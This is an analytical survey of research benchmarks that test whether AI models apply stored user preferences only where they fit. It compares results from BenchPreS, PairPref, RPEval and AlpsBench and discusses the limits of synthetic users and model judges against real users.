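Suppose the user who dislikes jazz asks for help planning a trip to New Orleans as a gift for their father, who loves jazz. An assistant that leaves out every jazz club has remembered the preference but misused it. Researchers call this over-personalization. PrefEval can't detect it, because the preferences in its test cases always apply.

Take a test with 50 requests where a stored preference should guide the answer and 50 where it should not. A model that always applies the preference scores 100% on the first half and misapplies the preference in all of the second half. The table compares it with two other models:

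| Model | Applied it where it belonged | Applied it where it did not | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always applies the preference | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never applies it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Usually judges correctly | 90% | 10% | 80 |

On a benchmark with only the first 50 requests, the model that always applies the preference would rank above the one that usually judges correctly whether to apply it. CUPID's contrastive items detect when a model uses the wrong preference, but they don't test cases where it should use none, because some preference from the history applies to every item.

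A test made up only of requests where preferences shouldn't be used has the opposite flaw, because a model without memory would pass it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions written for the speakers in LoCoMo's conversations to test whether a model brings up irrelevant memories, repeats the same ones, or agrees with the user at the expense of the facts. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a search of past chats and 48.2 with Mem0.

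Hu and colleagues also ran the memory systems on LoCoMo's recall questions. These questions test whether a system is useful overall, but not whether it uses a particular preference only when appropriate.

### BenchPreS and messages to other people

*BenchPreS*, which LG AI Research lists as a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, includes cases where a preference should be used and cases where it should not. The model writes a message on the user's behalf to someone such as a landlord, a tax official or a bank loan officer. Its memory contains five preferences and about 150 facts about the user. The preferences cover the assistant's role, format, tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname. In a letter to a tax official, for example, the model may follow a preference for bold text but should not follow one for jokes.

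The benchmark combines ten invented users with 39 pairs of recipient and task, which gives 1,950 decisions about individual preferences. About two thirds of the preferences should be left out. A model judge, DeepSeek-R1, checks whether each one appears in the message, and the researchers calculate two rates:

$$\text{Misapplication rate} = \frac{\text{unsuitable preferences applied}}{\text{all unsuitable preferences}}$$

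$$\text{Appropriate application rate} = \frac{\text{suitable preferences applied}}{\text{all suitable preferences}}$$

An ideal model would score 0% on misapplication and 100% on appropriate application. The table shows seven of the ten models tested. The last column gives the misapplication rate after the researchers added an instruction to include only suitable preferences and suppress the rest:

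| Model | Appropriate application | Misapplication | Misapplication with instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% | Not reported |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | Not reported |

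Models were especially bad at leaving out nicknames and emojis. In one failure, a model opened a loan application by calling the bank officer a "Financial Wizard." In another, it signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo," the user's nickname.

The researchers conclude that models which follow preferences more closely also over-apply them. Across the ten models, this pattern depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences, whether or not they were appropriate. The correlation between the appropriate application and misapplication rates is 0.49 with Mistral and 0.07 without it. The top five models in the table have almost the same appropriate application rate, but their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%. A developer can therefore reduce misapplication without making a model ignore the preferences it should follow.

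Comparisons within individual models provide better evidence. Turning on reasoning raised both rates for Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE, as one would expect if reasoning made them follow stored preferences more closely. But when the researchers also added an instruction to be selective, Qwen did better on both rates with reasoning than without.

The default prompt probably caused many of the errors, since it states that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed." The added instruction cut Gemini's misapplication rate by 74 points and its appropriate application rate by only 4. Gemini could evidently identify most of these preferences as unsuitable, but it didn't filter them out by default. In PrefEval, by contrast, models needed a reminder to use a preference.

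### How PairPref changes only the situation

In *BenchPreS*, a model can infer a lot about whether to use a preference from the recipient alone. For example, emojis are usually inappropriate in a message to a court clerk. *PairPref*, from September 2026, requires closer attention to the user's circumstances because each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the wording of the request the same and changes only the situation.

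In one pair of situations, a user who wants mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. The user is eating alone in the first situation, and in the second is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The user still has the preference in the second situation, but the researchers say it should no longer decide the order.

The model answers the two situations in each pair in separate calls. In the multiple-choice version, it sees the same four replies both times. One follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges this, one departs from it without comment, and one answers a different question. A pair counts as a success if the model picks the reply that follows the preference when the preference applies, and either reply that departs from it when it doesn't.

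The researchers also report selectivity, the difference calculated in the first table above. In the written version, the model sees no replies. For a pair to succeed, the model must use the preference only in the right situation, and both answers must suit their situations.

| Model | Selectivity, multiple choice | Pair success, multiple choice | Used preference in both written answers | Pair success, written answers |
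|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

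Claude Opus 5 was the best model at choosing a reply but one of the weaker ones at writing its own. In one example, the user insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand and wants advice on what to buy at a market, but the credit left on their wristband covers only the self-serve urn. Claude correctly picks the reply that recommends ordinary drip coffee. When it writes its own answer, it tells the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop.

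The multiple-choice scores partly reflect clues in the situations and replies. When the researchers removed the preference from the input, five models still scored between 28 and 37 points on selectivity, at least half their normal scores. For example, someone eating alone at a noodle restaurant may seem more likely to want a very spicy dish than someone sharing a bowl.

The scores for written answers come from a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the researchers did not check its ratings of these answers against human ratings. A judge that found preferences in answers that did not use them would make models look worse than they are. However, when the researchers withheld the preference from the model writing the answers, the judge's average score for preference use fell from 65–88 out of 100 to 8–16, so the judge was mostly detecting effects of the stored preference.

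A stricter prompt helped less than it had in *BenchPreS*. The researchers told models that a preference can be true without applying to the situation. GPT-6 Astra's success on written pairs rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the other four models tested still used the preference in both answers at least 72% of the time. In multiple choice, the prompt reduced misuse for all eight models, but seven of them also used the preference less often when it did apply.

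### RPEval and preferences implied in dialogue

*BenchPreS* and *PairPref* both supply the preference as a sentence in the model's memory, so a model can do well on them without being able to infer anything from a conversation. The memory systems in OP-Bench build their records from long dialogues, but the benchmark's score mainly rewards them for not using those records.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced RPEval, which includes both stated and implied preferences. To create the implied preferences, a model turned each stated preference into a dialogue, typically of about five turns, in which the user reveals the preference through experiences and reactions. The tested model must infer the preference and decide whether it matters to a new request.

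RPEval has three labels for how a model should treat a preference. The model should ignore a preference that has no place in the answer, support one that could improve the answer but isn't essential, and let one dominate if breaking it would make the answer wrong. For example, when a user who enjoys challenging routes asks for a weekend drive with the children, the correct label is "ignore," but GPT-4.1 suggested an unpaved gravel road and a hike on an unrestored part of the Great Wall.

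People chose that label correctly for 86% of the stated preferences that deserved it. The table shows the percentage that models got right, first with a prompt that asked them to judge whether the preference applied, and then with RP-Reasoner, a method that Feng and colleagues developed:

| Model | Stated, prompt | Implied, prompt | Stated, RP-Reasoner | Implied, RP-Reasoner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
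| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 16% | 66% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 48% | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 24% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 12% | 50% | 54% |

Models were not consistently worse at ignoring implied preferences than stated ones. A model can ignore a preference because it never noticed it, so this result doesn't show that the models inferred the implied preferences well.

RP-Reasoner asks how a user who wanted the preference used would have phrased the request, and compares that with the actual wording. A parent who wanted a rough mountain road for a family trip would probably have said so. It also estimates how likely someone with this preference would be to want it used here, then combines the two rankings to choose a label. The method raised overall accuracy for every model in both versions. With Qwen2.5-7B, though, accuracy on stated preferences that deserved the "support" label fell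 from 84% to 52%. (Qwen's RP-Reasoner results for single preferences are identical in the stated and implied versions, which may be a copying error.)

Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to attraction bias, a model's tendency to reuse words and ideas from its input. In their example, a user who likes lively reunions asks for a present for a moody cat, and the stored preference makes the model more likely to write words such as "lively" and "reunion." This one example doesn't establish how many of the failures attraction bias explains.

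They also argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The labels don't clearly support this, since the smallest model did worst on stated preferences. The written answers support it better. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-7B correctly ignored 38% of unsuitable stated preferences, while the three larger models ignored 2% to 8%.

### Deciding before answering

GPT-4.1 correctly labeled 28% of unsuitable preferences but left only 2% of them out of its written answers. Jang, Jun and Lee (September 2026) investigated this kind of gap in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* by running four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on BenchPreS and both versions of RPEval. They merged the "support" and "dominate" labels into "apply."

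They asked the models only to label each preference "apply" or "suppress," only to write an answer, or to do both in one response. They also tried a separate call, in which the model labeled the preferences first and then received its own labels in a new prompt for the answer. GPT-5.4 rated how strongly each answer reflected the preferences it should have left out, from 1 to 10. The table shows averages across the four models:

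| Measure | BenchPreS | RPEval, stated | RPEval, implied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctly suppressed, labels only | 88% | 78% | 71% |
| Correctly suppressed, labels then answer | 63% | 69% | 61% |
| Leakage, answer only | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Leakage, labels then answer | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Leakage, separate call | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

On BenchPreS, models that correctly rejected 88% of unsuitable preferences in a labeling task still used many of them in their answers. This is partly because the labeling prompt included instructions on when to suppress a preference, while in the answering task the models were instructed to use the stored information to write a response that suited the user.

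Leakage started lower for implied preferences than for stated ones, probably because the models failed to infer some implied preferences at all, rather than because they judged better when to use them. The answers also reflected suitable preferences less strongly when they were implied, averaging 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.5 for stated ones.

Jang and colleagues trace the problem to the decision. When models labeled the preferences and then answered, their answers usually followed the labels, but the labels themselves were worse. To find out why, the researchers measured how strongly a model leaned toward "apply" at the moment it chose a label:

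$$s = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress})$$

One experiment compared prompts that differed only in the task that would follow the labels. When that task was to write a personalized answer, $s$ rose in every combination of model and dataset, even though the model hadn't started writing the answer. For implied preferences, $s$ rose by 1.1 on average, which roughly triples the odds of "apply." When the task was just to print "Task completed," $s$ either barely changed or fell.

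The models could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before. Jang and colleagues conclude that having to answer biases a model toward applying preferences without making it less able to tell them apart. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of separate labels and answers because the prompts are closely matched. One result on BenchPreS fits this conclusion less well, because Gemma 4 31B also suppressed more of the suitable preferences when it had to answer, which a bias toward applying preferences would not cause.

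The researchers tested the explanation by subtracting each model's average rise from $s$ before the model chose a label. On average across the four models, the share of unsuitable preferences suppressed rose from 61% to 86% on BenchPreS, but only from 60% to 69% for implied preferences. This correction requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Any developer can use the separate call, but it requires a second request to the model. On BenchPreS, it reduced leakage from 9.3 to 2.2. For implied preferences, it was no better than labeling and answering in one response. Separating the decision can remove the bias, but it can't correct a preference that the model has inferred wrongly.

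An option that takes fewer resources is to reorganize the memory. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped stored memories by area of life instead of presenting them in one list. Across seven models, the best version reduced the leakage of memories into unrelated areas by 8.8% on average.

### Who decides that a preference is out of place

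For *BenchPreS*, three authors independently labeled the preferences and kept only the 94.3% on which they all agreed. They had also dropped situations where the answer depended on the relationship, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. These exclusions make the remaining errors easier to interpret, but they also remove the cases where an assistant would most need judgment. Some remaining labels may still not suit every user, since someone who has known their insurance agent for years might want to sign as "Rambo."

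Agreement in RPEval is similar, at about 92%. When an annotator disagreed with the label a model had proposed, Feng and colleagues showed them the model's reasoning and asked whether they had made a mistake. They kept the item if every dissenting annotator then accepted the label, and discarded the 3.8% of items where at least one did not. Some annotators may have corrected real mistakes, but others may have deferred to a plausible explanation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that personalization has no perfectly objective standard.

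Two annotators judged 200 pairs from *PairPref* and, in 99.25% of situations, agreed on whether the preference applied. However, the researchers had first revised the situations in 107 of these pairs, while the models' scores come from the original versions. In 16 of the revised pairs, both annotators thought the preference applied in the other situation, not the one originally labeled. The annotators' judgments matched the labels for all 93 unrevised pairs.

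The annotators agreed much less on what the assistant should do, choosing exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations. The coffee example shows why. Claude's advice to skip the urn counts as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might gladly walk to another shop. The annotators can judge what most people would do, but this user is described as unusually particular.

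Users can judge whether answers based on their own memories are better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with their personal memories and one without. When the model used memories where relevant, people preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the one without memories 41.9%. When it used them as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The results show that people often dislike personalization even when it is based on accurate information about them, but the percentages don't describe ordinary use because the researchers selected questions where memory changed the answer substantially.

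Users' judgments weren't very stable either. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in only 68%. Agreement is high in the other benchmarks partly because difficult cases were removed or revised. People also often missed over-personalization in PersEvalBench.

A benchmark could keep disputed cases and record how many people would want the preference used. A model would then lose few points for either using or ignoring the preference when opinion was evenly divided, and more when nearly everyone disagreed with its choice. The benchmark could also give credit for asking a question, such as how much spice the person sharing the noodles can tolerate.

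## Comparing benchmark results with real users

In most of the tests described so far, a language model generated the user, and in many, another model judged the response. Either choice could misrepresent how an assistant would serve real people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026), Lechen Zhang, Jiarui Liu and Tal August examined both. They studied extraction, selection and application in turn, using real conversations or human raters for each.

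The real conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats between people and AI assistants. The researchers grouped the chats by hashed IP address, a scrambled form of the user's internet address, to build a history for each user. After removing accounts that sent scripted messages, they kept the 16,573 users with at least three English conversations and more than 15 messages. For the extraction stage, they sampled 47 WildChat users and ten users each from CUPID, PrefEval and PersonaLens, another benchmark with synthetic users.

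### Extracting facts from real conversations

Llama 3.3 70B extracted user attributes, which are stable facts or preferences that hold in any context, from each user's conversations. Three annotators from Prolific then labeled each of the 1,983 attributes as making sense, uncertain or not making sense. The share labeled uncertain or not making sense was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones.

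GPT-5.4 sorted 1,225 doubtful attributes by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Overgeneralization | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt doesn't support the attribute |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
| Describing only the immediate task | 6.0% | |
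| Other | 3.7% | |

These 1,225 attributes are 62% of the total, so they presumably include any that at least one annotator doubted. Because 357 of them came from the synthetic sets, the table shows why extraction fails in general, not what makes real conversations harder.

The definition of an attribute also suits CUPID badly, because CUPID's preferences depend on context. If Llama infers from the Dr. Chen sessions that the user prefers classical proofs, an annotator who has seen the Dr. Park sessions should object, even though that is half of the right answer. The annotators also judged only the attributes Llama listed, and nobody recorded the ones it missed, so a model that listed two obvious facts per user would have scored very well.

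Ten users from each synthetic set are too few to compare CUPID with PrefEval, though the difference between the two sets combined and WildChat is probably real. Zhang and colleagues don't report matching the histories for length or topic, so longer real histories could explain some of that difference. Agreement between annotators was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.314.

Grouping by IP address is another weakness, since a family or an office can share an address and one person can use several. This probably doesn't explain the 22 points, because the annotators could check each attribute against the excerpt it came from. It would matter more in a CUPID-style test built from these histories, because two sessions with opposite preferences might come from one person who works with both Dr. Chen and Dr. Park, or from two people in the same department.

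Real users were not clearly more varied than synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues measured variety by how far apart users' attributes were in meaning. WildChat's real users scored 0.656, about the same as the synthetic users in CUPID (0.649) and below those in PrefEval (0.689) and PersonaLens (0.706). Many WildChat users talk only about coding. A filtered subset of 5,000 WildChat users scored 0.737, but the researchers had selected them partly for being unlike one another and did not do the same for the synthetic sets.

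Many of the extraction errors were fixable. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the annotations to flag doubtful attributes. It caught 93% of them, and 59% of its flags were correct. In a trial, Llama revised 250 flagged attributes, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. But vague statements are easier to accept, so a developer who copies this method should check that the revised attributes are still specific enough to be useful.

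### Choosing which facts matter

For the selection stage, Zhang and colleagues paired the WildChat users with 41 requests from LIMA, a collection of human-written instructions for training models. Three annotators and five models judged whether each of about 3,970 attributes should influence the answer to a request. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%.

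The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.597) more than the annotators did (0.426), but agreement between models and people was only 0.300. Agreement between two models was therefore weak evidence that their choices matched people's.

Keyword search had an F1 of 0.243 against the annotators' majority vote, and embedding search had 0.384. Untrained models did better, and training helped considerably:

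| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.272 | 0.979 | 0.426 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.334 | 0.819 | 0.474 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.372 | 0.838 | 0.515 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.267 | 0.942 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.611 | 0.674 | 0.641 |

The published figures imply that about 18% of the attributes in the test were relevant. A program that marked every attribute as relevant would therefore have an F1 of about 0.30, which is higher than the F1 for keyword search. Similar wording is a poor guide to relevance here, as it was in LoCoMo-Plus.

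Before training, Qwen3-4B treated a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about musical modes and scales. After training, it treated the answer as the same for anyone. The training rewarded it for matching the majority vote of three annotators, so it may have learned their standards rather than a general sense of relevance. The test was also small, and for RoBERTa it covered only five of the 41 requests.

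Some of the gap between people and models may come from the instructions, which counted an attribute as relevant if it would affect the response in any way. A model that would mention the user's creativity is answering truthfully when it marks creativity as relevant. Still, the result fits BenchPreS and PairPref, where models also used preferences too freely. The study may even understate the problem, because the researchers used Llama to discard user-request pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes. In ordinary use, the share of attributes that matter is probably below 20%.

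None of the WildChat users had asked any of these questions, though. People may ask an assistant more personal questions than the ones in LIMA, and then more of their history would matter.

### Whether personalized responses are better

In the last stage, five models each wrote a generic and a personalized response to the same request. The models received only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, so poor attribute selection can't explain the results. The annotators then rated their preference between the two responses in light of each attribute, from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized).

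They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, and the average rating was 3.18, slightly in favor of personalization. The same five models also acted as judges, and all of them were more enthusiastic:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 3.18 | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
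| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama gave the highest ratings of any judge, but its ratings also tracked people's most closely. A judge that rates too high can still rank well, and researchers can correct for the high ratings if they have some human ratings for comparison.

The correlations are low partly because the annotators disagreed with one another. Their ratings correlated at only 0.325, so a similar fourth annotator would correlate with their average at about 0.44. The best judges were not far below this. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained specifically to predict the ratings reached only about 0.3.

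The stronger argument against the judges is that their ratings were consistently too high. Spohn and colleagues found a possible reason in APM, where a judge rewarded fake familiarity. Liu and colleagues showed that the judges in PersEvalBench often misread how a history should affect a response. The human result is based on only 80 pairs of responses from the five models, too few to show which model personalizes best.

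A more basic problem is that the annotators were rating answers meant for someone else. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human raters choosing the better of two responses agreed with one another 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time on personalized ones. The personalized sample was small, but the drop is what we would expect if raters had to guess a stranger's tastes.

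### Asking the users themselves

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic judges could predict users' ratings of assistant replies. Ninety users rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5 during their own Chinese-language chats about planning trips, recipes, gifts or courses of study.

Judges that knew nothing about the user did poorly, with correlations of at most 0.21. A judge with notes on the user's earlier ratings and requirements reached 0.36. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the correlation was 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. Much of this improvement may come from knowing how generously a user rates, because reusing the user's rating of a similar earlier reply reached 0.33. The notes helped more with spotting replies the user disliked, raising F1 from 0.24 to 0.37.

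Wang and colleagues then used their judge to compare newer models on 300 of the replies. They describe this as a way to screen models before a user study, not a replacement for one. That seems right, since a judge with a correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation in users' satisfaction unexplained.

Ratings show that a user is unhappy, but interviews can also show why. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (March 2026), Nishant Balepur and colleagues tested MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports. It reads papers the user chooses, builds a profile of the user's interests, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. The user can edit the profile and the suggested changes, which the researchers call actions.

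In an initial conventional test with synthetic users, model judges that saw a user's profile preferred the tool's personalized actions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But in an early trial, five real users liked the two kinds about equally.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the tool. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. An author went through their 1,044 judgments and found nine common complaints, shown here with their frequency, apparently as a share of the disliked outputs of each kind:

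| Output | Complaint | Frequency |
|---|---|---:|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A claim true of only some of the user's papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit that everyone in the field shares | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
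| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of an action ignored | 22.8% |

The researchers say that their 16 automatic measures detected none of these problems. That may be slightly too strong for the last one, since they did measure how often reports followed the actions. The profiles show why such problems are hard to detect. By the automatic measure, 97% of the inferences from the model they chose for this step were consistent with the papers it cited. But an inference can be consistent with those papers and still be wrong about the person, for example by treating one paper's argument as a lifelong conviction.

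This is the same overgeneralization that Zhang and colleagues found in WildChat, and here the participants objected to it themselves. Some other complaints would be almost impossible to detect without asking participants, who rejected profile entries that were accurate but unimportant and turned down actions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out.

The test in which four model judges failed to predict the participants' satisfaction was hard because, for every disliked output, it included two that the same user had liked, one of them as close as possible in style to the disliked one. The researchers also used ordinary prompts with six examples, so a judge trained on more feedback might do better. The profiles came from papers rather than chats, so the frequencies in the table don't apply to assistants like those in CUPID.

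User studies of this kind are rare. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalization at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, had tested a system with its real end users.

### AlpsBench and preferences nobody confirmed

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AlpsBench* from 2,500 real WildChat conversations of 6 to 249 turns. They could not ask the users what they preferred, so they created the labels from the text.

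DeepSeek-V3.2 read each conversation and drafted a list of memories. Each entry records what the user said, whether it is explicit or implicit, and how confident the model is. The researchers kept only users with at least one implicit memory. Two annotators then checked the entries independently, and a further round of review settled their disagreements. GPT-5.2 used the checked memories to write new requests and reference answers, so this part of the benchmark is still synthetic.

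The checks show that two careful readers can find support for a memory in the conversation, but not that the user would agree with it. For example, if a user asks for three vegetarian recipes without saying they are for a guest, both annotators may reasonably but wrongly infer that the user is vegetarian, and this would still count as agreement.

Before the review, the two annotators' lists of memories matched with an F1 of 0.763. The best model scored 0.674 at extracting memories. If the two figures are comparable, the model was closer to the limit of what the labels can measure than its score alone suggests.

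That model was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also drafted the labels and judged the answers. Its lead over GPT-5.2 was 0.002, which even a small advantage from these other roles could explain. On extraction, the judge's decisions matched people's 73% of the time, the lowest rate among the benchmark's four tasks.

Models generally found implicit information harder to extract than explicit information. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 54% of what users had stated directly and 47% of what they had only implied, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 55% to almost zero. (These figures don't fit the rest of the results well. Qwen3-max found 44% and 36%, yet its overall recall was 62%, so the two analyses must count matches differently.)

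In a separate retrieval task, a model had to pick the relevant memory from a pool containing up to 1,000 random ones. With 1,000 random memories, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 49% for embedding search and 21% for keyword search. Random memories are easier to rule out than CUPID's misleading sessions.

Real users write fiction, play roles and draft letters for other people, and an assistant should not mistake any of this for facts about them. Synthetic histories seldom contain such cases, so AlpsBench is particularly useful for testing them. GPT-4.1 mini handled them correctly 26% of the time, and all seven memory systems built on it did worse, scoring 22% at best. Yet one of those systems, EverMemOS, raised the model's score for following preferences from 50% to 79%. A developer who tested it only on invented users who always speak for themselves would see this improvement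 but not the drop in accuracy on text that isn't about the user.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares WildChat users with 24 simulators. For 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, the researchers gave each simulator the real user's goal and had it talk to an assistant. A model then described how each real and simulated user made requests, responded, gave background and wrote. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across them.

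On this measure, 0 means no difference. Two matched groups of real users scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the closest simulators, scored 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones by their descriptions at least 91% of the time.

The larger gap for writing matters for CUPID because its users spend much of their time revising documents. The kind of difference also matters. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced how people reject suggestions, ask for alternatives and point out errors, which is the behavior CUPID relies on to reveal a preference. But it added thanks and pleasantries, and it failed to reproduce people's terse messages and blunt commands.

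The simulators also tended to resemble one another. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, differed from the other simulators by an average of 0.14 but from real coders by 0.387. This strengthens the earlier doubt about whether CUPID's bias test could detect habits that all the generating models share. Mixing two simulators helped only a little. The pairing of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 0.226 for coding.

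*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about GPT-4o, which plays the user in CUPID. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators carried out the same 165 customer service tasks with the same assistant. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did.

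Most simulated users gave the assistant more information up front than people did and complained less, which changed its results. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users also rated the conversation too favorably afterwards. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to imitate the human habits they had found, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

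Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the simulator could move an assistant's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. They also compared simulated users with people on 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. With American participants, the assistant's success rate was 31% on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, and only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user.

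Some of that pattern is chance, because the researchers set the difficulty levels from just five simulated runs per task, and a task that fails all five will often do better on a sixth. But the average success rates across the six levels were fairly close, at 50% with simulated users (by design) and 45.2% with American users, because errors at individual levels offset each other.

The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were also less accurate for the second group. A preference benchmark that simulates only one style of user could miss similar differences, for instance if a model misinterprets corrections more often when users phrase them in another dialect.

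None of this shows how much to adjust a CUPID score for real users, or even whether to raise or lower it. Real users would probably leave fewer hints, because they write shorter messages and stop once they have what they need. But CUPID forbids its simulated users to state a preference, while an impatient researcher might just write "no simulations, classical methods only," which would make the preference much easier to infer.

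### What each kind of test can establish

Synthetic tests are good for finding out why a model fails and whether changing it helps, because their designers know the target preference and can vary one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues did this with CUPID's misleading sessions.

The absolute scores on these tests mean much less than the rankings of assistants, because neither the users nor their preferences are real. Even the rankings could change with real users if one assistant handles short, impatient messages better than another.

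Real conversations labeled by people other than the users, as in AlpsBench, can show that a model makes unsupported inferences from the way people actually write. They are also the best source of difficulties that a benchmark designer wouldn't think to include, such as the fictional cover letter. They can't show how many of a user's preferences a model missed, because nobody has a complete list of those preferences.

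Only users can say whether an inference is true of them or whether an answer suits them, but their judgments also have limits. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons and found that people don't always give the same answer twice. And when a user dislikes an answer, evaluators can't tell whether the assistant failed at extraction, selection or application unless it shows its inferences along the way, as MyScholarQA does.

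Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Participants in their experiment acted out written instructions, so their goals were known. Researchers could do the same for preferences by giving people the personas and preferences from CUPID and having them hold the sessions themselves, which would take 400 short conversations for fifty items. Running the same models on the simulated and human versions of each history would then measure how much the simulated dialogue affects the scores.

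This would not show whether CUPID's preferences resemble those of real users. Testing that would require participants to bring their own work and write down what they want before any model tries to infer it.
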